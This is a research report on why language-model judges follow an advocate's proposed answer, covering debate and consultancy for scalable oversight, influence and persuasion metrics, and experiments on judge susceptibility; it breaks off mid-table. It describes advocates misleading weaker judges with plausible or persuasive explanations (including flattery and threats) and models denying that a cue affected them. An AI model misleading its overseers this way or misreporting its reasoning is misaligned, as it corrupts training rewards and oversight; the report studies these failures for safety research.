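# Why language-model judges keep following an advocate's answer, and how far prompts can prevent it

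## Language models as judges and advocates

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions. Developers also use them as judges, meaning that the model chooses an answer or rules on one that somebody else proposes.

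Judging can be as simple as picking an option in a multiple-choice question, but often it means grading responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common formats, in which the judge either scores a single response, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, or picks the better of two. Some developers also give the judge a reference answer to grade against, which helps on factual questions where the judge may lack the relevant knowledge. Language-model judges are attractive because they can grade large sets of responses without human annotators, and they can also write out their reasons.

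Developers can also use a judge's grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. For a programming exercise, a computer can determine the reward by running the code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that no such check exists for a short story or the design of an experiment, so developers rely on ratings from humans or other models. Human ratings are expensive and usually arrive late, while a model's ratings are cheap. The simplest method uses the judge's score as the reward, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses this method as one of its baselines.

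Such a judge does more damage by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one. A wrongful rejection only deprives the model in training of a reward, while a wrongful acceptance leads training to reinforce the flawed reasoning behind the answer. Elasky and colleagues therefore pay particular attention to wrongful acceptance.

Judges that pick their own answer, rather than grade one, often read another model's work because it may contain something they lack. *How Susceptible are LLMs to Influence in Prompts?* (Anagnostidis and Bulian, 2024) lists several such settings: a program looks up documents and pastes in what it finds, several models divide a task and pass on their conclusions, or one model criticises another's draft. The reasoning is usually more useful than the answer alone, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may still be able to check a solution line by line. But whoever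 writes the reasoning also decides what to leave out.

### One question, three arrangements

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) includes this sample question: "What is the capital of Canada?" The options are (A) Toronto, (B) Ottawa, (C) Vancouver and (D) Montreal, and the correct answer is Ottawa. In the simplest setup, the judge sees only the question and the options, and the answer it gives is its unaided answer.

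Suppose a second model is instructed to argue for Toronto. This model is an advocate, and the term also covers any model-written text that argues for one particular answer. The advocate might write that Toronto is the country's largest city, the home of its main stock exchange and the seat of a parliament. These claims are all true, but the parliament is Ontario's, and none of them makes Toronto the national capital. A judge with reliable knowledge of the answer can dismiss the argument at once, but one with only a vague knowledge of Canadian geography may not.

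In consultancy, the judge hears one advocate and no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for experiments with human judges. Each question had two possible answers, and a coin flip decided whether a single expert, the consultant, argued for the right one or the wrong one. The judge could question the consultant before deciding. For the Canadian question, the judge might ask which parliament sits in Toronto, and a consultant trying to win might give an accurate but irrelevant reply. In simpler versions, the judge only reads the argument.

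Consultancy is close to the ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks one model a question and then decides whether to believe the reply is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The assignment of sides is contrived, because developers do not normally order a model to defend a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose that rule to represent a worst case of training on human ratings.

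In a debate, a second advocate argues against the first. If the first says that Canada's capital is Toronto, the second can argue for Ottawa and point out that the parliament in Toronto is provincial and the federal Parliament sits in Ottawa. The judge reads both sides before ruling. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems. Two models state their answers, then take turns making short statements to win over a human judge, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the explicit claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the advocate for Toronto should lose to a competent opponent, and training should push both models toward honest argument. If it is false, debate rewards whichever model is better at misleading the judge.

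Experiments differ in some ways that affect what their results mean. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, both debaters write at the same time in each round and see each other's arguments only afterwards. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also study open versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would give anyway. An open consultant would presumably argue for Ottawa, since any capable model knows the answer. The open version is therefore closer to real use, while the version with assigned answers is a harder test of the judge. Elasky and colleagues also let the second model agree with the first if it finds no fault.

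Some researchers use "debate" to mean a group of models that discuss a question as equals and then vote. In this report, it always means opposing models that argue in front of a judge.

### The parts of a prompt

A model's prompt is everything it receives before it replies. A chat model's prompt has labelled parts. The system prompt comes first and sets a role or standing rules, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The user message contains the request. In the consultancy about Canada, the user message would contain the question, the four options and the advocate's case for Toronto, while the system prompt could contain a warning about advocates. The model's reply follows under its own label.

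Developers can also write the first words of that reply and let the model continue, which engineers call prefilling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in its technical reference, *Create a Message*. The user asks for the Greek name of the sun, with three lettered options, and the developer opens the reply with "The best answer is (". The model then naturally continues with a letter. The opening can determine more than the format, because the model treats those words as its own and tends to continue consistently with them. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject a request that ends in a half-written reply. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can still prefill replies, because they control the whole text.

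A prompt can also include a few example questions with their answers before the real question, so that the model picks up the pattern. This is called few-shot prompting, and a prompt with no examples is called zero-shot. The examples do not change the model itself, and their effect ends with the conversation. For the Canadian question, the examples might ask for the capitals of Australia and Brazil and give the right letter for each. If the right letter were B in every example, the model could pick up "answer B" instead of "name the capital". Anthropic advises varying the examples for this reason, and Kenton and colleagues balanced the position of the correct answer across theirs.

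Chain-of-thought is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. It can help because each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. If a judge first writes "Toronto is the capital of Ontario; the question asks about Canada", that distinction can inform the letter it chooses, but if it starts by restating the advocate's points, those points can influence its choice instead. Models used to need an explicit request to reason this way, but many recent ones do it by default. Anthropic lists several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, on which the reasoning mode is always on and the model adjusts how much it reasons to the difficulty of the question. For these models, comparing a judge that reasons first with one that answers outright is no longer as simple as changing the prompt's wording.

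### Reading an answer from probabilities

For multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can read the judge's answer from the model's probabilities, which is more exact than letting it write a reply and looking for the letter. Just before producing the letter, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including A, B, C and D. The experimenter takes whichever of those four letters has the highest probability as the judge's answer. In symbols, it is the letter *y* that maximizes *P*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the whole prompt.

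Suppose that, with no advocate present, a judge gives B (Ottawa) a probability of 0.50, A (Toronto) 0.30, C 0.06 and D 0.04. The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that are not option letters. The judge's answer is B, the most probable letter. To show how the judge divides its confidence among the four options, the experimenter divides each probability by their sum, 0.90. This gives Ottawa about 0.56 and Toronto about 0.33, and leaves B as the most probable option.

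Now suppose the advocate's argument raises Toronto's probability to 0.42 and lowers Ottawa's to 0.44. The judge's answer is still B, so a count of final answers would not reveal any change, but the probabilities show that the judge has moved most of the way toward a tie.

The method fails when a model begins its reply with "I believe the answer is A", because the first token is not an option letter. It also fails when the reply begins "A possible answer could be C", because the first token is the article "A", not the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes both failures and, as its title suggests, addresses them by writing the opening of the reply for the model. Models may also favour a letter because of its position in the list, so experimenters shuffle the options.

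Two further limits affect newer models. First, some companies do not release the probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, could get them from open models and in part from OpenAI's GPT-4o, but not from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models it examined. Second, if a judge reasons before answering, the probabilities at the start of its reply do not describe its final answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes about its own confidence measures. Experimenters generally have to work from the written answers of such judges. Scores from older and newer studies may therefore come from different kinds of measurement, even when the judge is asked the same question.

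### Why a weaker judge should supervise a stronger model

The discussion so far applies to any judge model, but safety researchers worry about the case where the judge knows less than the model it judges.

Much of today's model training depends on people telling good answers from bad ones. Khan and colleagues expect that, as models overtake human expertise, non-experts will be overseeing experts. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work under those conditions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that in debate, one such method, the judge may be a person or a weaker model. A weaker model costs less than human time, and in experiments it can stand in for a person overseeing an AI system that does not exist yet.

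The hope is that a weak judge can still be useful because checking an answer is easier than producing one. Irving and colleagues give the example of the board game Go. A novice shown one move by a champion program cannot tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of the program replies, and the two play on to the end, the novice only has to count the score. Debate is supposed to do the same for arguments, by breaking a claim the judge cannot assess into smaller claims until it reaches one the judge can assess.

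Experimenters have to create the gap between judge and advocate artificially. One way is to withhold information from the judge. Michael and colleagues asked questions about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not, so the judges depended on the experts' arguments and a few verified quotations. Another way is to use a less capable model as the judge and show it the same material as everyone else. Kenton and colleagues argue for including this second kind of gap, since future systems will presumably exceed people in mathematics, logic and many other abilities, as well as in access to documents. The kind of gap affects what counts as good judging, because a judge that sees the whole problem can check the advocate's claims, while one that has not read the story has to take some of them on trust.

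In either case the judge is useful only if its verdict depends on whether the answer is right. A judge that endorses whatever the advocate proposes is exactly as accurate as the advocate. If the advocate is right 90% of the time, the judge's 90% accuracy looks respectable, even though it has approved every one of the advocate's errors. Such a judge is useless as a source of reward, because right and wrong answers receive the same reward. A judge that gives way only to polished arguments is arguably worse, because training then rewards polish. Michael and colleagues describe this danger for human raters, where training produces models that merely sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true from false.

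Ignoring the advocate is not a general solution either, because a judge that did so completely would be left with its unaided answer, and consulting the stronger model would be pointless. Overseers need a judge that changes its answer only for good reasons, and the easiest way to ask for this is in the prompt. How far do language-model judges follow an advocate when its argument does not justify doing so, and how much of this can a prompt prevent? Why does the same kind of prompt help some models, have no effect on others, and make some worse?

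## What counts as influence, and when it is a fault

Anagnostidis and Bulian measured influence by having an advocate argue for every option of a question in turn, right or wrong. In the Canadian example, the judge would face the same question four times, each time with a case for a different city. The influence score is the share of trials in which the judge picks the advocate's city. A judge that answers Ottawa every time agrees with the advocate in one of the four trials and scores 0.25. A judge that always picks the advocate's city scores 1. A judge that follows the advocate on Toronto and Ottawa but not on Vancouver or Montreal scores 0.50.

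The printed formula is, in slightly simplified notation:

Influence = average over questions *i* of Σ*ⱼ* 1[*ŷᵢⱼ* = argmax *P*(*y* | *xᵢ*, *eᵢⱼ*)]

Here *xᵢ* is the question, *ŷᵢⱼ* is its *j*-th option and *eᵢⱼ* is the advocate's argument for that option. The bracket equals 1 if the judge's most probable answer is the proposed one, and 0 otherwise. The scores in the paper's comparison of prompts run from 0.61 to 0.96, and they make sense only as averages, with each question's sum divided by its number of options. On a four-option question, a judge that ignores the advocate would have a sum of 1, and a judge that always follows it would have a sum of 4. Sums below 1 would mean that the judges avoided whatever the advocate proposed, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

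The advocate argues for each option once, so a judge that ignores it and gives the same answer in every trial still agrees with it once. The floor is therefore one divided by the number of options. Anagnostidis and Bulian do not give a floor for their results, but we can calculate one from their option counts. Of their eight question sets, two have two options per question, one has three, three have four, one has five and one averages 3.89. The average of the eight floors is about 0.32. (It would be 0.29 if every argument counted equally, because questions with more options produce more arguments.) A score of 0.60 on these questions therefore shows less influence than it seems to, since a judge that never read the arguments would get more than half of that score.

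### Different judges, same score

A single score is not enough to tell whether following the advocate helps or hurts the judge. Suppose a judge answers 70% of four-option questions correctly on its own. If it ignores the advocate, it agrees with 70% of the arguments for right answers. Its other 30% of answers are split among the three wrong options, so it agrees with 10% of the arguments for wrong answers. The table compares this judge with four other invented judges with the same unaided accuracy.

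| Judge | Agrees when the advocate is right | Agrees when the advocate is wrong | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advocate | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Accepts only right answers | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Mostly learns | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Is only misled | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Always follows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third and fourth judges both score 0.40, although the third accepts every right answer, while the fourth gains nothing from good arguments and accepts three times as many wrong answers as before. The first two judges also score the same, even though one has perfect discernment and the other pays no attention. A prompt that lowers the score to its minimum may therefore have produced either of these two.

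Anagnostidis and Bulian therefore also report influence separately for right and wrong proposals. The floor for right proposals is the judge's unaided accuracy, and the floor for wrong ones is its unaided error rate divided by the number of wrong options.

The floor also affects how much credit a countermeasure deserves. Residual influence is the part above the floor that remains:

Residual influence = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

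If a prompt lowers the score on four-option questions from 0.90 to 0.60, the raw score falls by a third, but the residual influence is 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.54, so the prompt has removed nearly half of the influence. A value above 1 means that the prompt increased the influence, and a negative value means that the judge now avoids the advocate's answer. The ratio is unreliable when the first score is close to the floor, because the divisor is then very small.

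Calculating residual influence separately for right and wrong proposals is safer than pooling them. Suppose the judge with 70% unaided accuracy agrees with 95% of right proposals and 60% of wrong ones, and a prompt lowers these figures to 75% and 30%. The residual influence is 0.05 / 0.25, or 0.20, for right proposals and 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.40, for wrong ones. The pooled residual of 0.37 would make the prompt look successful, even though it removed 80% of the useful influence and only 60% of the harmful influence.

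### Removing the text or reversing it

The influence score needs a floor because it counts cases in which the judge would have given the proposed answer anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, avoid this by testing each case separately. They record a model's answer with a piece of text in the prompt, then remove the text and sample four more answers. The text counts as influential if the model first gave the answer it supports and at most one of the four new answers matches. It counts as non-influential if the model first gave a different answer, or if at least three of the four match. They leave the remaining cases, in which two of the four match, unscored.

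By this test, an advocate's case for Ottawa does not influence a judge that would have said Ottawa anyway. That judge's verdict independently confirms the advocate's answer. If the judge says Ottawa only because the advocate did, its verdict adds no evidence.

If a judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the influence score minus the floor equals the share of cases in which the judge switched to the advocate's answer, minus the share in which it abandoned its original answer after the advocate endorsed it. The removal test counts these two groups separately, but it misses some influence. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a text can reinforce an answer without changing it. Their definition also records no influence if a case for Vancouver moves the judge from Ottawa to Toronto, because the judge did not adopt the answer the text argued for.

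Probabilities can reveal smaller movements. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a persuasion score for a piece of context:

Persuasion = Σ*ₐ* *P*(*a* | context) × log [*P*(*a* | context) / *P*(*a*)]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the answer's average probability across many contexts. The score is zero if the context changes nothing. In the earlier example, Toronto rose from 0.30 to 0.42 and Ottawa fell from 0.50 to 0.44. If we use the unaided probabilities as *P*(*a*) and group all other answers together, the formula gives about 0.035.

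If removing a text changes the judge's answer, the judge may have been responding to what the text recommended or merely to the presence of more text. To distinguish these, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, by Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), presented each choice in three versions: with no cue, with a cue favoring option A, and with the same cue reversed to favor option B. The choices were mostly between groups of people, such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. The cues included short statements of preference, claims about surveys, and sample decisions.

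They measure steerability as the change in the log-odds of the option a cue favours, where the odds are that option's probability divided by the alternative's. A cue backfires if it lowers those odds. Asymmetry is the difference in steerability between the two directions. In one extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 chose an option 47% of the time without a cue. One sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour raised this to 95%, and the reverse sentence lowered it to 2%. The shifts are similar in percentage points (48 and 45), but in log-odds they are about 3.1 and 3.8, because the less-chosen option fell to 5% with the first sentence and 2% with the second.

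On average, cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points across three test sets, while repeating the prompts without cues moved them by only 1 to 2.5. Even where a model had no detectable initial preference, the effects of the cues were asymmetric in about 40% of the conditions in two of the three sets. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in one set and 0.2% in another. These were moral choices without a correct answer, so the figures are a poor guide to factual questions, but the same method can be used to study them. In Anagnostidis and Bulian's design, the advocate already argues for each option, but averaging the results hides any asymmetry between options.

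Judges are unreliable when asked whether the advocate swayed them, although asking would take much less work than any of this. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to name any supplied information that their answer depended on. The best model scored only 0.66 on user suggestions, where guessing would score 0.50. In a follow-up by Blandfort and colleagues, models correctly identified the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78% of significant backfires.

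### Sycophancy, anchoring and persuasion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user more than the evidence warrants. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures it as a slope, which is how much the confidence a model expresses in a claim rises as the user appears to favour the claim more. A slope of zero means the user's apparent stance makes no difference, and a negative slope means the model's confidence falls as the user appears to favour the claim more.

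An advocate is not the user, so a judge can follow it without being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate sycophancy from other influence by giving a model the same opinion twice, once as the user's and once as an unnamed third party's. Only the extra shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy. They reason that anyone's opinion is evidence, and that a rational model may give it some weight.

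More recent experiments suggest that the user matters less than the word "sycophancy" implies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by taking questions that a model answered correctly and adding a claim for a wrong answer, attributed to different sources. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than either. When a user and a more trustworthy source each backed a different wrong answer, models that changed their answer tended to side with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Trying to please the user therefore explains at most part of why a judge follows an advocate.

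The same experiments show that a low rate of following can mislead, because a model that seems robust may also rarely adopt suggestions from credible sources. In a comparison where half of the added claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

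Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by whether the support available at the time warranted it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Splitting scores by correctness is a useful approximation of this standard over many questions, but it can go wrong in any single case because good evidence sometimes points to a false answer.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows that an advocate's influence on the judge should depend on what the judge knows about the advocate. In the Canadian example, the judge's unaided confidence was 0.56 for Ottawa and 0.33 for Toronto. Suppose the judge has reason to think that the advocate is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other options. When the advocate names Toronto, the judge's confidence in Toronto should rise to 0.93, even before it reads the argument. If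 the judge knows instead that an experimenter assigned the advocate's answer at random, the choice of Toronto is not evidence for Toronto, and only the argument should change the judge's confidence. An experimenter who does not tell the judge how the advocate got its answer can hardly treat every change of answer as undue influence.

Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value on a person's or model's judgment, even if nobody offered that value as evidence. In classic experiments, seeing an arbitrary number shifts people's later estimates. Anagnostidis and Bulian suggest that the advocate's answer works as an anchor, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this. They added three random numbers as wrong options to school-level mathematics problems and had an advocate argue for those numbers. When the advocate only asserted the wrong number, the influence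 score was 0.98. When it also gave an explanation, the score was 0.16. The judge saw the wrong number both times, so if anchoring alone were responsible, the score should not have fallen so far. Perhaps the judge treated the bare number as an answer key, or the explanation exposed the error or supplied useful working. A cleaner test of anchoring would mention a number without recommending it.

Persuasion, unlike anchoring, works through reasons. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, note that a judge in court must be open to persuasion, but not unduly so. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, measure this with a balanced test. In half of the dialogues the model has the right answer and should keep it, and in the other half it has a wrong answer and should change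 it.

They also show that a test that measures only resistance to persuasion can miss poor accuracy. When they asked Llama-3.1-70B whether it was sure of its answers, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 73% to 40%. A version trained only to resist persuasion lost less than half a percentage point. However, its accuracy before the challenge was just 44%, averaged over three training runs that varied widely, so many of the answers it kept were wrong.

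### Where the definitions disagree

An advocate might argue that Ottawa is Canada's capital because it is the country's largest city. The answer is right, but the reason is false and would not support the answer even if it were true. If the argument persuades a judge that was leaning toward Toronto, a score that separates changes to right answers from changes to wrong ones counts this as useful influence. A standard based on the support available to the judge counts the change as unwarranted, because the judge reached the right answer by luck.

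Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge whether proposed answers to questions about images were correct. When they attached an explanation taken from a different question, the share of correct answers that the judges rejected rose by 30.7 percentage points, from 23% to 54%. Explanations with no real content had little effect. Plausible explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers (a change of criterion) without clearly improving their ability to tell them apart (discriminability).

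Rejecting a right answer because its argument is bad is a fault in some tasks but not in others. If the task is only to check whether the answer is correct, an irrelevant explanation should not normally change the verdict. If the verdict will be used as a training reward, marking the response down may be justified, because training would reinforce the bad reasoning too. Developers need to tell the judge whether to grade only the answer or the reasoning as well.

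A prompt should influence a judge more when the judge has no knowledge of the subject from training. Du and colleagues compare a question about Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, whose enmity is described in a model's training data, with one about two unknown people called Susie and Alia. If the prompt mentions a hug, that should affect the answer about Susie and Alia much more. They found that context generally changed a model's answers less when the subject had probably appeared often in its training data.

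If a judge rates four options at 25% each, even a slight reason is enough to make one option the favourite. The judge could follow the advocate every time, giving an influence score of 1, and still be reasoning correctly. After a weak argument, it might reasonably raise an option from 25% to 30% but not to 99%, yet it would give the same answer in either case. Experimenters can therefore learn little about undue influence on such judges from counting answers, and need probabilities or stated confidence.

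A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring what it should use. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, studied 13 models that classify requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe. They changed background information, such as the meaning of a new slang term, to measure what they call context-sensitivity. Separately, they changed the definition of "unsafe" to measure what they call steerability. Both are the share of verdicts that change, so the researchers also look at accuracy to see whether the changes are the right ones.

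The judges responded to background information roughly as good judges should. It helped when they lacked it. On requests containing terms or events from after July 2024, explanations raised the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did no notable harm. On requests in four other languages, where the judges probably already knew most of the local terms, explanations brought no consistent benefit.

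The definitions had much less effect. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive topic was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts, although more than 15% should have changed under the new policies. The judges were about as accurate without the original policy in the prompt as with it, so they seem to have been applying a standard learned in training.

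Misunderstanding does not explain this well. When the researchers kept the altered rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, steerability more than doubled. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and a few others misclassified many harmful requests that this policy allowed.

No advocate was involved here, and the person who writes a policy has more authority than an advocate. But a judge that sticks this closely to its prior view could score near the minimum on an influence test and appear independent. Ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the problem either, because Alloula and colleagues found no consistent correlation between a judge's steerability and its agreement with human labels.

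## How far judges follow an advocate when nothing is done to stop it

When the prompt included no countermeasure, older models followed an advocate most of the time. Anagnostidis and Bulian tested three open-weight models (Llama-2-70b, Mixtral and Falcon-40b), and each adopted the advocate's answer in roughly 80% to 94% of trials.

Four of their eight question sets, PIQA, SIQA, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, test everyday reasoning about objects and people. WikiQA and GPQA test knowledge, and specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's very hard questions. The questions in QuALITY and BoolQ are about a passage of text. The researchers used 198 questions from GPQA, 115 from WikiQA and 200 from each of the other sets, 1,513 in total.

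Llama2 was the advocate for all three judges. Its prompt stated that a particular option was correct and asked for a few sentences explaining why, without indicating that the option might be wrong. For GPQA, QuALITY and BoolQ, the prompt also included reference material that the judge lacked, such as an expert's explanation or part of the passage. This material supported the right answer, so the advocate had to distort it when arguing for a wrong one.

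The judge saw the question, the options and the advocate's argument, which the prompt introduced as an explanation "to help you with your answer". A second version replaced the argument with one sentence giving the advocate's opinion. Both versions asked only for a letter, and the researchers wrote the start of the judge's reply before reading the probabilities. The judge therefore could not reason in writing, and nothing in the prompt gave it a reason to distrust the advocate.

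The table below shows the influence scores and how far each one lies along the range from the floor of about 0.32 to the maximum of 1.

| Judge | Score with explanation | Distance from floor to 1 | Score with opinion only | Distance from floor to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | 0.865 | 80% | 0.938 | 91% |
| Mixtral | 0.885 | 83% | 0.922 | 89% |
| Falcon-40b | 0.845 | 77% | 0.797 | 70% |

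Llama2 and Mixtral followed an opinion more often when it came without an argument. Anagnostidis and Bulian found this surprising and suggest that an argument gives a model the chance to detect flaws. Falcon, the third judge, followed an opinion more often when it came with an argument.

### What the judge knew and what it heard about the advocate

Judges resisted wrong proposals better on question sets where their unaided accuracy was high. Mixtral, the most capable of the three judges, was also the best at telling right proposals from wrong ones. Anagnostidis and Bulian conclude that a judge's tendency to give in depends largely on its unaided accuracy.

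A small part of this relationship comes from how agreement is measured. On four-option questions, a judge that ignores the advocate agrees with a wrong proposal 3% of the time if its unaided accuracy is 90%, and 20% of the time if its accuracy is 40%. If the judge instead follows the advocate in four cases out of five and otherwise keeps its own answer, that gap shrinks to about three percentage points. Any larger difference between question sets has to come from judges resisting the advocate more on some sets than on others.

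On questions that a judge cannot answer, such as many in GPQA, its confidence is more informative than its score. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.70, for example, about 70% of them are right. Falcon was fairly well calibrated on its own, while the other two judges were overconfident. After an advocate gave its opinion, Falcon became overconfident too, in both its right and wrong answers, and it made no difference whether the advocate explained its opinion.

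The researchers also varied the advocate's apparent authority by presenting it as a six-year-old, a twelve-year-old, an undergraduate, a PhD student or a university professor in the field. They gave the judge one of the same roles. Judges in low-ranking roles followed every kind of advocate more readily. Judges in high-ranking roles gave more weight to higher-ranking advocates, and all judges followed the professor about equally often.

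These effects were small, even though a six-year-old's opinion on graduate-level physics should count for almost nothing. The advocates also wrote in character. The "PhD student" wrote that it could "confidently state" its answer, and the "child" ended with an exclamation mark, so the judges may have been responding to the writing as well as to the stated rank.

Stated confidence had a similarly limited effect. When the prompt included a sentence stating the advocate's confidence, Mixtral's probability for the proposed answer partly reflected the stated level. Llama2 and Falcon also responded to it but remained very confident throughout.

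### Larger judges and better advocates

Anagnostidis and Bulian expected larger models to be easier to influence, because earlier research had found them more sycophantic. They paired Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as judges and advocates. According to the header of their results table, which puts advocates in the rows and judges in the columns, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 0.67 to 0.71, the 13-billion judge 0.69 to 0.72, and the 70-billion judge 0.92 to 0.93.

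The advocate's size mattered much less. Replacing the smallest advocate with the largest raised the score by at most 0.044. Even this increase may not be meaningful, because the largest judge and advocate together scored 0.927 in this test, while Llama-2-70b scored 0.865 in the main comparison. The paper does not explain this larger difference.

Recent evidence suggests a larger role for the advocate's skill. *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* measured how frontier models respond to legal arguments written by different advocate models. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Differences in skill are easier to see when two advocates compete than when one argues alone, especially if the judge already agrees with the single advocate nine times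 in ten.

### Does the quality of the argument matter?

Anagnostidis and Bulian draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In their abstract, they conclude that explanations sway models "irrespective of the quality of the explanation", but in an appendix they conclude that models can identify wrong reasoning. As evidence for the second conclusion, they cite their arithmetic test, in which explanations cut the score for wrong answers from 0.98 to 0.16.

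The main experiment supports a narrower version of the first claim. The researchers counted an explanation as good if the answer it defended was right and bad otherwise, and nobody rated the explanations themselves. But wrong options in a commonsense quiz are usually written to be tempting, and a fluent model can defend one in three sentences without an obvious mistake. The high scores show that judges often accepted such defences, but not that they would have accepted any argument. Mixtral's greater resistance to wrong proposals on familiar subjects counts against that broader claim.

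Random wrong options, like those in the arithmetic test, are hard to defend. If the answer to a word problem is 18 and the advocate has to defend 731, its working must contain an error, probably an obvious one. The test is therefore evidence that Llama-2-70b can resist an explanation when the error in it is easy to see. It provides little evidence about subtler errors, or about subjects where an argument has no steps to check.

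The score of 0.16 is also hard to interpret because the paper does not report the judge's accuracy without explanations. If the judge would have answered 52% of these questions correctly on its own and ignored every explanation, it would agree with each wrong number 16% of the time. If its unaided accuracy was higher, the explanations still influenced it. The drop from 0.98 is nevertheless too large to dismiss, and it shows that an unsupported assertion can mislead a judge more than a bad argument, because it gives the judge nothing to check.

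### Fixed answers with different explanations

More recently, Cai and colleagues tested the 14 image-reading judges described earlier on the JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation) benchmark. These judges rule on a single proposed answer instead of choosing from a list.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.4 could answer when it reasoned at length. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, proposed the answers, 84 of them right and 96 wrong. It was not told to argue for wrong answers, so its errors were ordinary mistakes.

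The judges then saw each answer with different texts, while everything else stayed the same. The plain justification was an 80- to 100-word explanation that GPT-5.4 mini wrote after answering. The chain-of-thought explanation was the reasoning it had produced along with the answer. For the persuasive versions, it rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. The judges chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the two "incorrect" verdicts as rejections.

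When wrong answers came without an explanation, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. They rejected 29.7% when the answers came with a plain justification, 28.6% with a chain-of-thought explanation, and 29.9% with a persuasive one.

Overall accuracy barely changed, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. With plain justifications, the share of right answers they rejected fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. Rounded to whole answers, the average judge caught 29 of the 96 wrong answers, down from 41, and accepted 73 of the 84 right ones, up from 64. Its correct verdicts fell from 105 to 102 out of 180. That is a drop of less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss that the judge was approving twelve more wrong answers.

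The judges also reversed verdicts they had given firmly. Of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added, and called 23% "definitely correct". When the explanation had no real content, they accepted only 10%, which gives an idea of how much verdicts vary for other reasons.

The averages don't show the large difference between smaller downloadable models and commercial ones. The table groups the judges and compares their verdicts with and without a plain justification.

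| Judges | Wrong answers rejected, no explanation | Wrong answers rejected, plain justification | Right answers rejected, no explanation | Right answers rejected, plain justification |
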